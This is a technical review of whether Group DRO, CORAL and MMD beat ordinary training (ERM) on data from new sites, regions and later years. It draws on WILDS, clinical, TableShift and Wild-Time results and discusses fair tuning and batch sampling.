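The most recent data are the most valuable for training, so it makes sense to retrain on all the data once the settings are fixed. No later data then remain for early stopping, so the developer has to set the number of training steps in advance, based on the earlier runs, and accept that the final model has not been tested on data from a later year.

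Under subpopulation shift, held-out data from the training domains are suitable for validation, but the developer should select for worst-group accuracy instead of the average. Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. If a group has 100 validation examples and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 4 points. The best of 20 equally good models with independent errors would then appear to score about 87% by chance. In practice the models share the same validation examples, so the effect is smaller, but the winning validation score is still too optimistic to report as a result.

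### How the batches change the objective

The way training code fills its batches is a hidden setting that can change results as much as a penalty does. WILDS's *Get started* guide describes two ways to draw examples. The standard loader, meant for ERM, shuffles all the training data. The group loader first picks some domains and then draws a fixed number of examples from each. By default every domain has the same chance of selection, whatever its size. The two loaders therefore minimise different averages:

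$$\text{standard: }\sum_{d=1}^m\frac{n_d}{n}R_d\qquad\qquad\text{group: }\frac1m\sum_{d=1}^m R_d$$

Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patches. The standard loader gives them 80%, 15% and 5% of the objective, while the group loader gives each a third. The group loader therefore raises the smallest hospital's weight almost sevenfold, even without a penalty or robust objective. If each batch contains eight patches from every hospital, one pass through the largest hospital's data takes 1,000 batches, and each patch from the smallest hospital appears 16 times on average. This repetition can lead to overfitting at the small hospital.

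CORAL and MMD normally use a group loader, so comparing them with ERM on the standard loader mixes the effect of the penalty with that of resampling. Resampling explains CORAL's gain on CivilComments, where Koh and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 65.6% for CORAL and 56.0% for ERM. Balanced sampling with no penalty reached 66.2%, so the penalty gave no visible improvement.

DomainBed avoids this confusion by giving every method, including ERM, a batch of equal size from each training domain. Its "ERM" therefore weights domains equally, as Group DRO does when its step size is zero. This makes DomainBed the cleaner test of the penalties, but it doesn't show how ordinary shuffled training, which most developers would otherwise use, would have done.

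A published comparison should include its batch-sampling settings. The WILDS configuration copied into the data library Meerkat has separate settings for the number of domains per batch, whether those domains must all be different, and whether each domain has an equal chance of being drawn.

### Giving ERM the same budget

A method can look better than ERM just because its inventors tuned it more. Suppose a method's test accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher reports the best of 20 runs for a new method and a single run of ERM, the new method will look about 3.7 points better on average, even if the two are equally good. That is four times CORAL's average lead in DomainBed. Choosing the run by validation accuracy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a larger search also finds more good settings.

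A fair procedure for a developer with several sites or years of data could go as follows:

1. Set aside the final test sites or years, and don't use them until the end.
2. Divide the remaining data into validation blocks that match the intended use, such as regions or later years, and choose one measure, such as average or worst-site accuracy.
3. Include two versions of ERM, one with shuffled data and one with the same domain sampling as the other methods.
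4. Give every method the same number of random trials, with the same ranges for learning rate, weight decay and training length. Add the penalty weight, bandwidth or group step size where a method has one.
5. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range. If it is a setting that all methods share, extend it for all of them.
6. Train the chosen settings again with several new random seeds, and compare the averages and the spread at each site.
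7. Evaluate each method once on the final test data.

With five blocks, 20 trials and five candidates (the two versions of ERM, plus Group DRO, CORAL and MMD), the search takes 500 training runs. Ten new seeds for each candidate add 50 more. This is practical for a small network or a classifier on fixed features, but not for a large network that takes days to train. For a large network, it is better to leave out a method than to tune it badly.

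Giving each method the same number of trials still slightly favours ERM, because it has fewer settings to tune. One remedy is to include very small penalty weights in the search. With a weight near zero, CORAL and MMD are almost the same as ERM with equal domain sampling, so they shouldn't do much worse if the selection rule is reliable. If CORAL falls well behind ERM even after such a search, the harm from the penalty probably wasn't visible in the validation data.

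### Recent work on selection

Recent benchmarks are designed to make selection depend less on luck. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which compares methods on graph data such as molecules, searches larger ranges than before and chooses settings by their average score over three runs. Averaging reduces the random error in each setting's score by a factor of about 1.7. In ten runs of the chosen settings on one split of a molecule dataset, CORAL scored 70.7, ERM 69.6 and Group DRO 68.2, with standard deviations between 2.2 and 2.9. CORAL's lead of 1.1 points over ERM is about the size of its standard error, so ten runs are too few to tell whether CORAL is better.

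Another approach is to average the network's parameters over many training steps instead of picking a single checkpoint. Accuracy at a new site can jump up and down during training while validation accuracy hardly changes, so relying on any one checkpoint is risky. Averaging smooths out these jumps, which makes the exact stopping point matter less.

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) adds parameter averaging and other components to ERM. Each one raised accuracy, in some cases by more than two points. That is more than twice CORAL's average lead over ERM in DomainBed, so a new comparison should give ERM these improvements too.

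## Do they beat ordinary training at new sites and in new regions?

On held-out cameras, hospitals, countries and regions, Group DRO, CORAL and MMD have mostly matched ordinary training (ERM) or done worse. Their few gains are small or depend on how the researchers selected the models. The main evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from networks that are small by current standards.

### How WILDS tests a method

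Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift substantially lowered ERM's performance. They left out shifts that ERM handled well, including changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars. This selection should favour the alternatives to ERM, because every remaining dataset leaves room to improve on it.

Four of the ten datasets mainly test a change of place:

| Task | Training domains | Test domains | Score |
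|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 243 cameras | 48 other cameras | Macro F1 |
| Tumour detection | 3 hospitals | 1 other hospital | Accuracy |
| Wealth from satellite images | 13 or 14 African countries | 4 or 5 other countries | Correlation with surveyed wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower |
| Wheat detection | 18 sessions in Europe | 21 sessions in North America and Australia | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |

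A wheat session is a set of photographs from one field, date and sensor. The model draws a box around each wheat head it detects, and its accuracy on an image is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, missed heads and false boxes. A model that finds 30 heads, misses 10 and draws 10 false boxes scores 60%.

Koh and colleagues did not tune the methods equally. They generally chose the learning rate and L2 penalty for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They tried three penalty weights for CORAL, but kept Group DRO's step size at its default of 0.01. Group DRO usually needs strong regularisation, but the best ERM setting on the wildlife images had no L2 penalty, so Group DRO had to rely on early stopping there. It might have scored higher with its own tuning.

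| Task | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.8 (0.1) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Tumour detection, accuracy (%) | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| Wealth, correlation | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) |
| Wheat, accuracy (%) | 51.2 (1.8) | – | 47.9 (2.0) |

Koh and colleagues did not test MMD, and they left CORAL out of the wheat task because it is hard to adapt to object detection.

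The figures in brackets are standard deviations. For the cameras and the wheat they describe three runs, and for the tumours ten. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

Only two differences in the table clearly exceed the noise, and in both the method does worse than ERM. Group DRO trails ERM by 7.1 points on the cameras, where the standard error of the difference is about 1.4, so the gap is five standard errors. CORAL trails ERM by 10.8 points on the tumours, which is 3.4 standard errors. CORAL's lead of 1.8 points on the cameras is 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs. Group DRO's deficit on the tumours is well within the noise.

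Group DRO's deficit on the wheat is 2.1 standard errors, which is uncertain by itself. But the deficit is probably real, because Group DRO also did worse on the validation sessions in Asia and Africa, scoring 66.2% to ERM's 68.6%, with standard deviations of only 0.4 for both.

For the wealth figures, Koh and colleagues divided the 23 countries in five ways and trained once on each division. The standard deviations therefore mostly reflect that some countries are harder than others, and can't be used to judge the gap between two methods. Group DRO also had a lower correlation than ordinary training in the validation countries (0.46 against 0.51) and in new places within the training countries (0.54 against 0.57), which suggests that it really does perform worse on this task.

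One reason may be that Group DRO's groups did not match the score. Koh and colleagues used countries as groups, but the score was based on whichever of urban or rural areas had worse results, usually rural areas. A model could equalise its losses across countries and still do badly in each country's rural areas. The squared-error loss may also have been a poor guide for Group DRO, since it tends to be larger in countries with a wider spread of wealth, even if the model ranks their villages well.

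### Why Group DRO may suffer with hundreds of cameras

Koh and colleagues give no reason for Group DRO's poor result on the wildlife cameras, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The number of images per camera ranges from one to 8,494 over the whole dataset. ERM saw each of the 129,809 training images 12 times, whereas Group DRO sampled every camera equally often. Over the same total number of draws, each camera would be sampled about 6,400 times, so each image from a camera with ten images would appear about 640 times. The network can memorise the images from such a camera without learning much about animals.

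Equal sampling can't be the whole explanation, though, because CORAL also sampled the cameras equally and scored 32.8. The changing group weights are a more likely cause. With 16 images per batch, each camera would appear in about 6,200 batches over the full training. If one camera's loss stayed just 0.1 above another's, its weight would end up about

$$\exp(0.01\times6200\times0.1)\approx500$$

times as large. Early stopping would reduce this, but a few cameras could still dominate.

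The cameras that Group DRO gives the most weight are not necessarily the most informative. Some ecologists gave every frame in a burst the same species label, even those taken after the animal had left. A camera with many of these mislabeled frames keeps a high loss whatever the network learns, so Group DRO gives it more weight.

The other scores fit this explanation. On new days at the *training* cameras, Group DRO's macro F1 was 37.5 and ERM's was 47.0, so most of the gap was present even without a change of site. At the new cameras, though, Group DRO's accuracy was 72.7%, slightly above ERM's 71.6%. The loss therefore seems to fall on rare species, which count as much as common ones in macro F1 but hardly affect accuracy. If most of the weight goes to a few cameras, the network learns little from the rare animals at the others.

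Results on a laboratory dataset in WILDS suggest that this problem can occur even when domains are similar in size. The task is to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received, and the domains are 33 experiments with about 1,230 training images each. Group DRO scored 23.0% on new experiments and ERM scored 29.9%, with standard deviations of 0.4 or less. The experiments used four types of cell, and the models did worse on the rarest type. Koh and colleagues suggest that such differences make it harder for methods that treat every domain alike to work well. Lasting differences in difficulty between domains may harm Group DRO more than differences in size.

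Group DRO doesn't always fall further behind ERM when there are more domains. WILDS also includes a dataset of product reviews, with far more reviewers than there are cameras, and Group DRO was only half a point behind ERM on it.

### Why CORAL may have failed at the fifth hospital

A plausible reason for CORAL's loss of 10.8 points on the tumours is that the test hospital's slides look unusual, and aligning features across the three training hospitals doesn't ensure that the test hospital's features will match theirs. In theory, alignment also does harm when sites differ in how common each class is, but that can't explain this loss, because Koh and colleagues balanced the tumour and healthy patches at every hospital.

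In the wildlife camera data, by contrast, the mix of animals varies from camera to camera, as does the share of empty images, which is about a third overall. CORAL still did slightly better than ERM, although theory predicts that these differences would hurt it. That prediction applies when alignment succeeds, and here alignment was probably weak because a batch of 16 images covered only two cameras by default.

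The result is solid for the fifth hospital, but that is only one hospital with ten slides. ERM's accuracy there also depended heavily on tuning. It fell from 70.3% to 65.8% when Koh and colleagues chose its settings on patches from the training hospitals instead of the validation hospital.

### Intensive care and chest X-rays

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared eight methods, including Group DRO and CORAL but not MMD. They tuned all eight equally, trying ten random settings for each method, keeping the best and repeating the whole search five times.

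The first task was to predict, from the first 48 hours of records, whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. The 30,680 patients came from hospitals across the United States. The models were trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South. Hospitals with no recorded region were used for validation.

The second task was to diagnose chest X-rays. The models were trained on two large American collections, validated on a third, and tested on PadChest, the only collection from outside the United States. In one version the network predicted eight diagnoses at once, and in the other only pneumonia.

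The score is AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher predicted risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Zhang and colleagues selected models in two ways, and trained ERM on data from the test site to see what was achievable. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the five searches.

| Task and selection data | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO | ERM trained at the test site |
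|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, training regions | 0.879 (0.015) | 0.870 (0.020) | 0.856 (0.012) | 0.852 (0.009) |
| Deaths, validation hospitals | 0.871 (0.020) | 0.857 (0.024) | 0.860 (0.014) | 0.852 (0.009) |
| Eight diagnoses, training collections | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.855 (0.010) | 0.856 (0.004) | 0.894 (0.006) |
| Eight diagnoses, validation collection | 0.845 (0.014) | 0.850 (0.009) | 0.860 (0.009) | 0.894 (0.006) |
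| Pneumonia, training collections | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.841 (0.022) |
| Pneumonia, validation collection | 0.697 (0.046) | 0.735 (0.017) | 0.730 (0.034) | 0.841 (0.022) |

The intensive-care task had almost no harmful shift. ERM trained in three other regions did at least as well in the South as ERM trained there, so a robust method had no loss from the shift to correct. Using one unnecessarily can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty weight in the methods that have one, performance in the South fell, and settings close to ERM did best.

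The X-rays are a better test, because a model trained on PadChest did clearly better than one trained elsewhere. CORAL led ERM by 0.038 on pneumonia under both selection rules, which is about 1.6 standard errors with training-collection selection. CORAL's results also varied much less between searches, but five searches are too few to establish that difference. On the eight diagnoses, CORAL had no consistent lead, although a general benefit from aligning hospitals should have appeared there too, because the hospitals were the same.

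On the eight diagnoses, Group DRO beat ERM by 0.015 when models were selected using the validation collection, but trailed it by 0.006 when they were selected using the training collections. Group DRO's best score was 0.860 and ERM's was 0.862, so Group DRO's lead comes from a poor choice of ERM model when selecting on the validation collection.

### When researchers add a misleading clue

Zhang and colleagues also altered the data to create shifts of known strength. In the simplest case, they gave the model an extra column that was a corrupted copy of the outcome. In the strongest version, this column matched the true outcome for all patients in one training region, 90% in the second and 80% in the third, but only 10% in the South. A model that relied on it would rank patients in the South almost backwards.

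With models selected on the training regions, ERM's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.305, while Group DRO scored 0.317 and CORAL 0.359. CORAL's gain of 0.054 over ERM is about two standard errors, but its model was still worse than guessing. Selecting models on the validation hospitals, where the column was right half the time, helped far more than either method, raising AUROC to 0.678 for ERM, 0.677 for Group DRO and 0.689 for CORAL.

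In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to patients' recorded weight at admission. The noise tended to be higher for patients who died in the training regions and lower for those who died in the South. In one version, ERM scored 0.388, Group DRO 0.422 and CORAL 0.440. When they made the training regions differ more in the strength of this misleading link between weight and death, the scores rose to 0.556, 0.614 and 0.600. The greater variation gave every method, including ERM, more evidence that the link was unreliable.

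The third alteration removed patients selectively, which is closer to what happens in real data collection. It made the sex with the higher death rate differ between the training and test data. Among the remaining patients, 80% of men and 5% of women died in the Midwest, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the South.

| AUROC in the South | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not told the patient's sex | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.776 |
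| Model told the patient's sex | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.657 |

Leaving out one column raised ERM's score by 0.114, more than ten times the largest gain from either method. For pneumonia, ERM instead scored higher with the patient's sex as an input (0.669) than without it (0.640), though these scores varied a lot between searches. Zhang and colleagues also found no method that was both fairer between the sexes than ERM and more accurate overall.

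These experiments show that the methods can help a little when one strong, simple clue is misleading and its link to the label varies across the training regions. Real hospitals differ in many subtle ways at once, which may be why Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent gain on the unaltered X-rays.

### Regions in survey data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested all three methods. In three of TableShift's 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, the domains are regions of the United States. These three tasks are to predict whether someone voted in a presidential election, whether a household received food stamps, and whether a worker earned at least $56,000. Each method had 100 tuning trials, and the best trial was selected using held-out data from the training regions.

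The fair ERM baseline is a multilayer perceptron, the same kind of simple neural network used for Group DRO. The table also includes CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and, like the baseline, doesn't use domain labels. The first column of scores is for a model that always gives the more common answer.

| Accuracy in the new region (%) | Commonest answer | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | MMD | CatBoost |
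|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 75.4 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| Food stamps | 78.0 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| Income | 60.2 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

Group DRO scores about the same as ERM, while CORAL and MMD score lower on all three tasks. The voting test has only 2,772 people, so each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, and the differences on that task are uncertain. The other two tests have 48,878 and 75,911 people, with margins of less than half a point. MMD does especially poorly on food stamps, where it is only 0.6 points better than always answering "no".

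The margins don't include variation between training runs, because Gardner and colleagues ran the full search once for each method. They repeated the search with other random seeds for five models on three tasks and found little change.

On food stamps, CORAL and MMD were less accurate than ERM by about the same amount in the training regions and the new one, so their drop between the two was nearly the same as ERM's. On income, they started lower than ERM and also lost more accuracy in the new region: 2.6 points for CORAL and 4.8 for MMD, against 1.5 for ERM. Income also had the largest change in class frequencies of the regional tasks, with the share of high earners rising from 32% to 40%. This would be expected if alignment does harm when class frequencies differ between regions, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

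Across all tasks and models, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the change in label frequency and the drop in accuracy. They also found that models that did better in the training domains tended to do better in the new ones. Given both findings, giving up accuracy at the known sites to make features more similar across sites seems unpromising.

On the nine TableShift tasks on which all the methods were run, the ERM network averages 79.5% in new domains, Group DRO 79.1%, CORAL 77.7% and MMD 77.4%. CatBoost averages 81.8%. TableShift's published averages put Group DRO ahead of the ERM network, at 79.1% to 77.4%, because ERM's average includes a tenth task, predicting pupils' answers at new schools, on which it scored only 58.3%. Gardner and colleagues did not run Group DRO, CORAL or MMD on that task because its more than 700 training domains made them impractical.

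Two of those nine tasks, both about patients in intensive care, are almost no use for comparing the methods, because ERM, Group DRO, CORAL and MMD all scored within 0.1 points of always giving the most common answer. On one of them, CatBoost reached 67.4% and the networks reached 54.4%, so a better basic model helped far more there than any way of using the domain labels.

Gardner and colleagues also combined Group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no evidence that it helped. They suggest that Group DRO may mainly improve weak networks, because it outperformed the simple network. That advantage disappears on the shared tasks, so Group DRO may not have improved the simple network either.

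### Do the gains hold up?

CORAL's lead on the wildlife cameras is the best-known win at new sites. A standard *t*-test on the three runs gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, so a lead this large would not be very surprising if the methods were equally good. On the 32 validation cameras, CORAL scored slightly lower than ERM, 37.0 against 37.4. Tuning ERM on the training cameras instead of the validation cameras lowered its test score from 31.0 to 29.8, a drop two-thirds as large as CORAL's lead.

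Koh and colleagues did not report an ERM run that sampled cameras equally, so the gain may come from CORAL's sampling rather than its penalty. CORAL did worse than ERM on these cameras in the later experiments with unlabelled images. On Terra Incognita with training-domain validation, its lead over ERM was smaller than the uncertainty.

CORAL's result on pneumonia has stronger support in one respect, because the tuning was equal and CORAL led under both selection rules. But the result covers only one disease at one test site, and ERM's scores varied widely. The comparison is worth repeating with more searches and several test hospitals. Group DRO has no comparable result at a new site. Its lead of 0.2 points on food stamps is within the margin of error, and its lead on the eight diagnoses depends on the selection rule.

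With this many comparisons, a few leads of about two standard errors would appear by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the clear losses to ordinary training, but unequal tuning may have enlarged those in WILDS. CORAL and MMD's losses in TableShift are more convincing because every method had 100 tuning trials.

Newer papers don't necessarily provide new evidence about the old methods. In 2025, Jeong and colleagues reported scores for CORAL and Group DRO on the camera, tumour and wealth datasets that are identical to those from 2021. They probably copied the scores instead of tuning the methods again, so their own method's lead over Group DRO partly reflects Koh and colleagues' fixed settings.

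ERM has improved, and colour augmentation or pre-training alone adds more than ten points to its score on the tumour data. The WILDS leaderboard has one track for this data that bans colour-specific techniques and pre-training, and another that allows them. Both require ten runs. A score from the second track is evidence for a training objective only if ERM was given the same advantages.

The last table gives each method's score minus ERM's, so a positive number means the method did better. The clinical results are for models selected on the training domains. A difference counts as clear if it exceeds three standard errors, which for the survey tasks reflect only the sampling of test cases.

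| Task, measure and year | CORAL | Group DRO | MMD | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 (2021) | +1.8 | −7.1 | – | Group DRO worse |
| Tumour detection, accuracy points (2021) | −10.8 | −1.9 | – | CORAL worse |
| Wealth, correlation (2021) | −0.01 | −0.06 | – | Can't be calculated |
| Wheat, accuracy points (2021) | – | −3.3 | – | None |
| Deaths in intensive care, AUROC (2021) | −0.009 | −0.023 | – | None |
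| Eight X-ray diagnoses, AUROC (2021) | −0.007 | −0.006 | – | None |
| Pneumonia, AUROC (2021) | +0.038 | +0.007 | – | None |
| Voting, accuracy points (2023) | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.1 | None |
| Food stamps, accuracy points (2023) | −2.2 | +0.2 | −2.9 | CORAL and MMD worse |
| Income, accuracy points (2023) | −2.2 | 0.0 | −4.5 | CORAL and MMD worse |

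## Do they beat ordinary training in later years?

On data from later years, Group DRO, CORAL and MMD have usually scored about the same as ordinary training (ERM) or worse. One likely reason is that none of them uses the order of the years. Swapping the labels "2010" and "2015" throughout the training data would leave all three objectives unchanged.

### A trend that the methods miss

Suppose an outcome depends on one input through $y=\beta_t x+\text{noise}$. The slope $\beta_t$ is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in three training years and 1.6 in the test year. The input has mean zero and variance one in every year, and each training year supplies the same amount of data. A model that predicts $bx$ then has an expected squared error in year $t$ that exceeds the noise by

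$$(b-\beta_t)^2$$

ERM minimises the average of this excess over the training years, so it chooses the average slope, 1.2. Group DRO minimises the largest excess, so it chooses the midpoint between the lowest and highest slopes, which is also 1.2. Its weights settle at zero on the second year, one half on the third and one half on the first, which is the least like the test year.

Both models have an excess error of 0.16 in the test year. A model trained only on the last year has a slope of 1.4 and an excess error of 0.04. No weighting of the three training years gives a slope above 1.4. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of those years, so it doesn't apply to a year with a slope of 1.6.

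Fitting a straight line to the three slopes would predict 1.6 exactly, but this works only if the trend continues:

| Slope in the test year | ERM or Group DRO (1.2) | Last year only (1.4) | Extrapolated trend (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, the trend continues | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1.4, the trend stops | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.2, the trend reverses | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

### What alignment across years erases

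CORAL and MMD also give 1.2 if the feature is $x$ itself, because $x$ has the same distribution every year and there is nothing to align.

The result is worse if the data contain a clue to the date. Suppose each input also includes a marker $z$, such as image sharpness, that equals 1, 2 and 3 in the three training years and 4 in the test year. The correct prediction is then $(0.8+0.2z)x$ in all four years. ERM could learn this rule, though a neural network might not extend it reliably to $z=4$. But the correct prediction has a variance of 1.00, 1.44 and 1.96 in the three training years, so CORAL and MMD penalise any feature that encodes it. The easiest way to remove the penalty is to ignore $z$, which brings the slope back to 1.2.

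Alignment tends to erase the differences between years, including information a model needs to follow a trend. It can still help when those differences have nothing to do with the label, as when a new scanner makes every image a little brighter. Alignment also conflicts with accuracy when labels become more or less common, and Yao and colleagues found such shifts in label frequency in every dataset of their Wild-Time benchmark.

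### How to turn years into domains

A timeline has no natural boundaries like those between hospitals, so developers have to choose how to divide it into domains. They can use single years, separate blocks of several years or, as in Wild-Time, overlapping windows. A window of $L$ years that moves one year at a time over $T$ years gives $T-L+1$ domains.

Overlapping windows reduce the weight of the most recent year. Seven years of data give five three-year windows. Each of the three middle years appears in three windows, but the last year appears in only one. If training draws equally from every window and all years are the same size, the last year supplies one in 15 training examples, compared with one in seven under ordinary shuffling.

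Sampling equally from time windows reduces the last year's share of training draws more when datasets grow over time. In Wild-Time's land-use data, 21,404 of the 76,863 training images come from 2012, the last training year, so ordinary shuffling gives that year 28% of the draws. Equal draws from all nine possible three-year windows would give it about 4%. Yao and colleagues list only three windows for this task, so the actual share may have been different.

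Defining the domains as overlapping time windows instead of single years raised the average score in 11 of 12 comparisons for CORAL and Group DRO, but never by more than 2.0 points. Separate blocks did worse than overlapping windows on five of the six tasks, but they raised Group DRO's accuracy on land use from 43.9% to 48.7%.

### Land use: later years and the worst region

On the land-use task in WILDS, Koh and colleagues measured worst-region accuracy on images from 2016 onwards at 32.3% for ordinary training (ERM), 31.7% for CORAL and 30.8% for Group DRO. These differences are small, since ERM's score on this task varied by about 1.5 points between runs in the later experiments with unlabelled images. Neither method recovered any of the roughly 16 points that ERM lost to the shift.

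Groups that would help here are hard to define. Grouping by year doesn't specifically lead Group DRO to give African images more weight. Grouping by region does little to increase their weight either, because Africa became the worst region only in the later images, which the training losses don't cover.

### Wild-Time, task by task

Yao and colleagues tested CORAL and Group DRO, but not MMD, on six tasks:

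| Task | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|
| Tell male from female pupils in American school portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Predict readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| Predict death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| Assign news headlines to 11 categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
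| Assign preprint titles to 172 subjects | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

They tried several dates for splitting each timeline and kept the one with the largest drop in the performance of ordinary training (ERM), which should make it easier for another method to beat ERM. They tuned every method on held-out data from the training years.

The next table gives average scores over the test periods, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. Scores are accuracies in percent, except those for deaths, which are AUROC multiplied by 100.

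| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | CORAL, later years | Group DRO, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 98.0 (1.4) | 79.5 (6.2) | 77.5 (2.2) | 77.1 (1.7) |
| Land use | 58.1 (0.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 49.4 (0.4) | 43.9 (0.6) |
| Readmission | 73.0 (2.9) | 61.3 (3.5) | 57.3 (4.5) | 56.1 (4.4) |
| Deaths | 90.9 (0.6) | 72.9 (9.0) | 78.0 (2.6) | 76.9 (4.7) |
| News | 79.4 (0.1) | 70.4 (1.2) | 70.1 (0.6) | 69.5 (0.5) |
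| Preprints | 53.8 (0.2) | 45.9 (1.0) | 42.3 (0.6) | 39.1 (0.5) |

Both methods do worse than ERM on land use and preprints, by more than five standard errors in each of the four comparisons. No other difference clearly exceeds the noise.

On land use, Group DRO and CORAL already did worse than ERM on held-out images from the training years, scoring 46.6% and 52.6% compared with 58.1%. The change over time is therefore not the main cause of their low scores. Group DRO may have been undertrained. Yao and colleagues describe using a strong L2 penalty and early stopping for it, and all methods trained for only 3,000 batches of 64 images, or about two and a half passes through the data.

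CORAL's result on preprints is more informative about shift over time. CORAL scored 53.3% in the training years, almost the same as ERM, but 3.6 points lower than ERM in the later years. Alignment may have removed clues to how subjects were changing, or sampling the time windows equally may have given too little weight to recent titles. A run of ERM with the same sampling would separate the two explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

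CORAL and Group DRO scored higher than ERM only on deaths, where ERM's results varied so much that both leads are less than one standard error. With separate blocks instead of overlapping windows, CORAL scored 71.6 and Group DRO 72.8, both slightly below ERM. CORAL's figures also look odd. It averaged 78.0 over the two test periods and scored 64.8 in the worse one, which implies about 91 in the better one, higher than its 88.8 in the training years.

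The domains used in the two hospital tasks are also unclear. The published settings specify windows of three time steps, but each step is already a three-year block, and the training period contains only two steps.

To check whether the later data were simply harder, Yao and colleagues trained ERM on all periods. This raised accuracy in the later years from 70.4% to 78.1% on news and from 45.9% to 52.1% on preprints. These gains may be overstated, because the test set contains every example from the later years and the paper doesn't mention removing the ones used in training. On readmission, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, even though the model had trained on later patients. The 12-point drop on that task may therefore have little to do with outdated training data, in which case there was no temporal shift for CORAL or Group DRO to correct.

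### Intensive care from 2008 to 2019

Outdated models can cause practical problems in hospitals. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) gives the example of a widely used sepsis model that the company Epic developed on data from 2013 to 2015. The model did worse than expected on 2018 and 2019 data from Michigan Medicine and raised many false alarms. A difference between hospitals may have contributed.

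Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, separated time from place by using patients from a single hospital in Boston. They also tested all three methods. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database in which anonymisation hides the exact year, so they divided about 39,000 intensive-care patients into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, a neural network had to predict four outcomes:

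- a stay of more than three further days
- death in hospital within seven days
- the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours
- sepsis within seven days

The shift was measured by comparing a model trained on data from 2008–2010 with models trained on each later period. The largest gap in AUROC was 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101), for sepsis in 2017–2019. The gaps were smaller for death and ventilation.

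Guo and colleagues then trained Group DRO, CORAL, MMD and ERM on the three periods up to 2016 and tested them on 2017–2019. Some models were significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but the researchers describe all the differences as relatively small. In the abstract, the differences in AUROC range from −0.003 to 0.050, but it is unclear whether a positive number means better or worse than ERM. The 0.050 is probably a loss, since a gain of that size would contradict their conclusion that the methods failed to improve on ERM.

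CORAL and MMD did no better with unlabelled data from the test period. Guo and colleagues gave them between 100 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019, and the number of patients made no meaningful difference.

The tuning results are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues used 35% of the 2014–2016 patients for validation, and the penalties they selected were usually too weak to affect training much. Stronger penalties didn't improve performance. Using these patients for validation also left less recent data for training. The training set included only 45% of the 2014–2016 patients, compared with 85% from each earlier period, so the most recent period supplied less than a quarter of the training patients.

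Newer data helped more. Training ERM on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049, although it was still as much as 0.071 below a model trained on 2017–2019 itself. Guo and colleagues also translated the sepsis results into outcomes for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%:

| Training data | Test period | Missed cases, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
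|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, aligned with unlabelled 2017–2019 data | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The aligned model in the fourth row uses an adversarial network, rather than CORAL or MMD, for the same purpose. It raises one fewer false alarm than ERM trained on the same labelled data.

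### Why MMD collapsed on news popularity

More recent work on temporal domain generalisation often includes CORAL and MMD as baselines. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 methods on seven datasets, though Group DRO is not among them. It trains the methods on roughly the first half of each timeline, validates them on the next sixth and tests them on the final third.

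One dataset contains 24 months of articles from the news site Mashable, and the task is to predict how widely readers share each article. Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 65.9% accuracy on it, CORAL 65.8% and MMD only 51.3%. MMD's accuracy fell from 58.9% in the first test month to 47.4% in the last, while ERM's fell from 66.6% to 64.6%.

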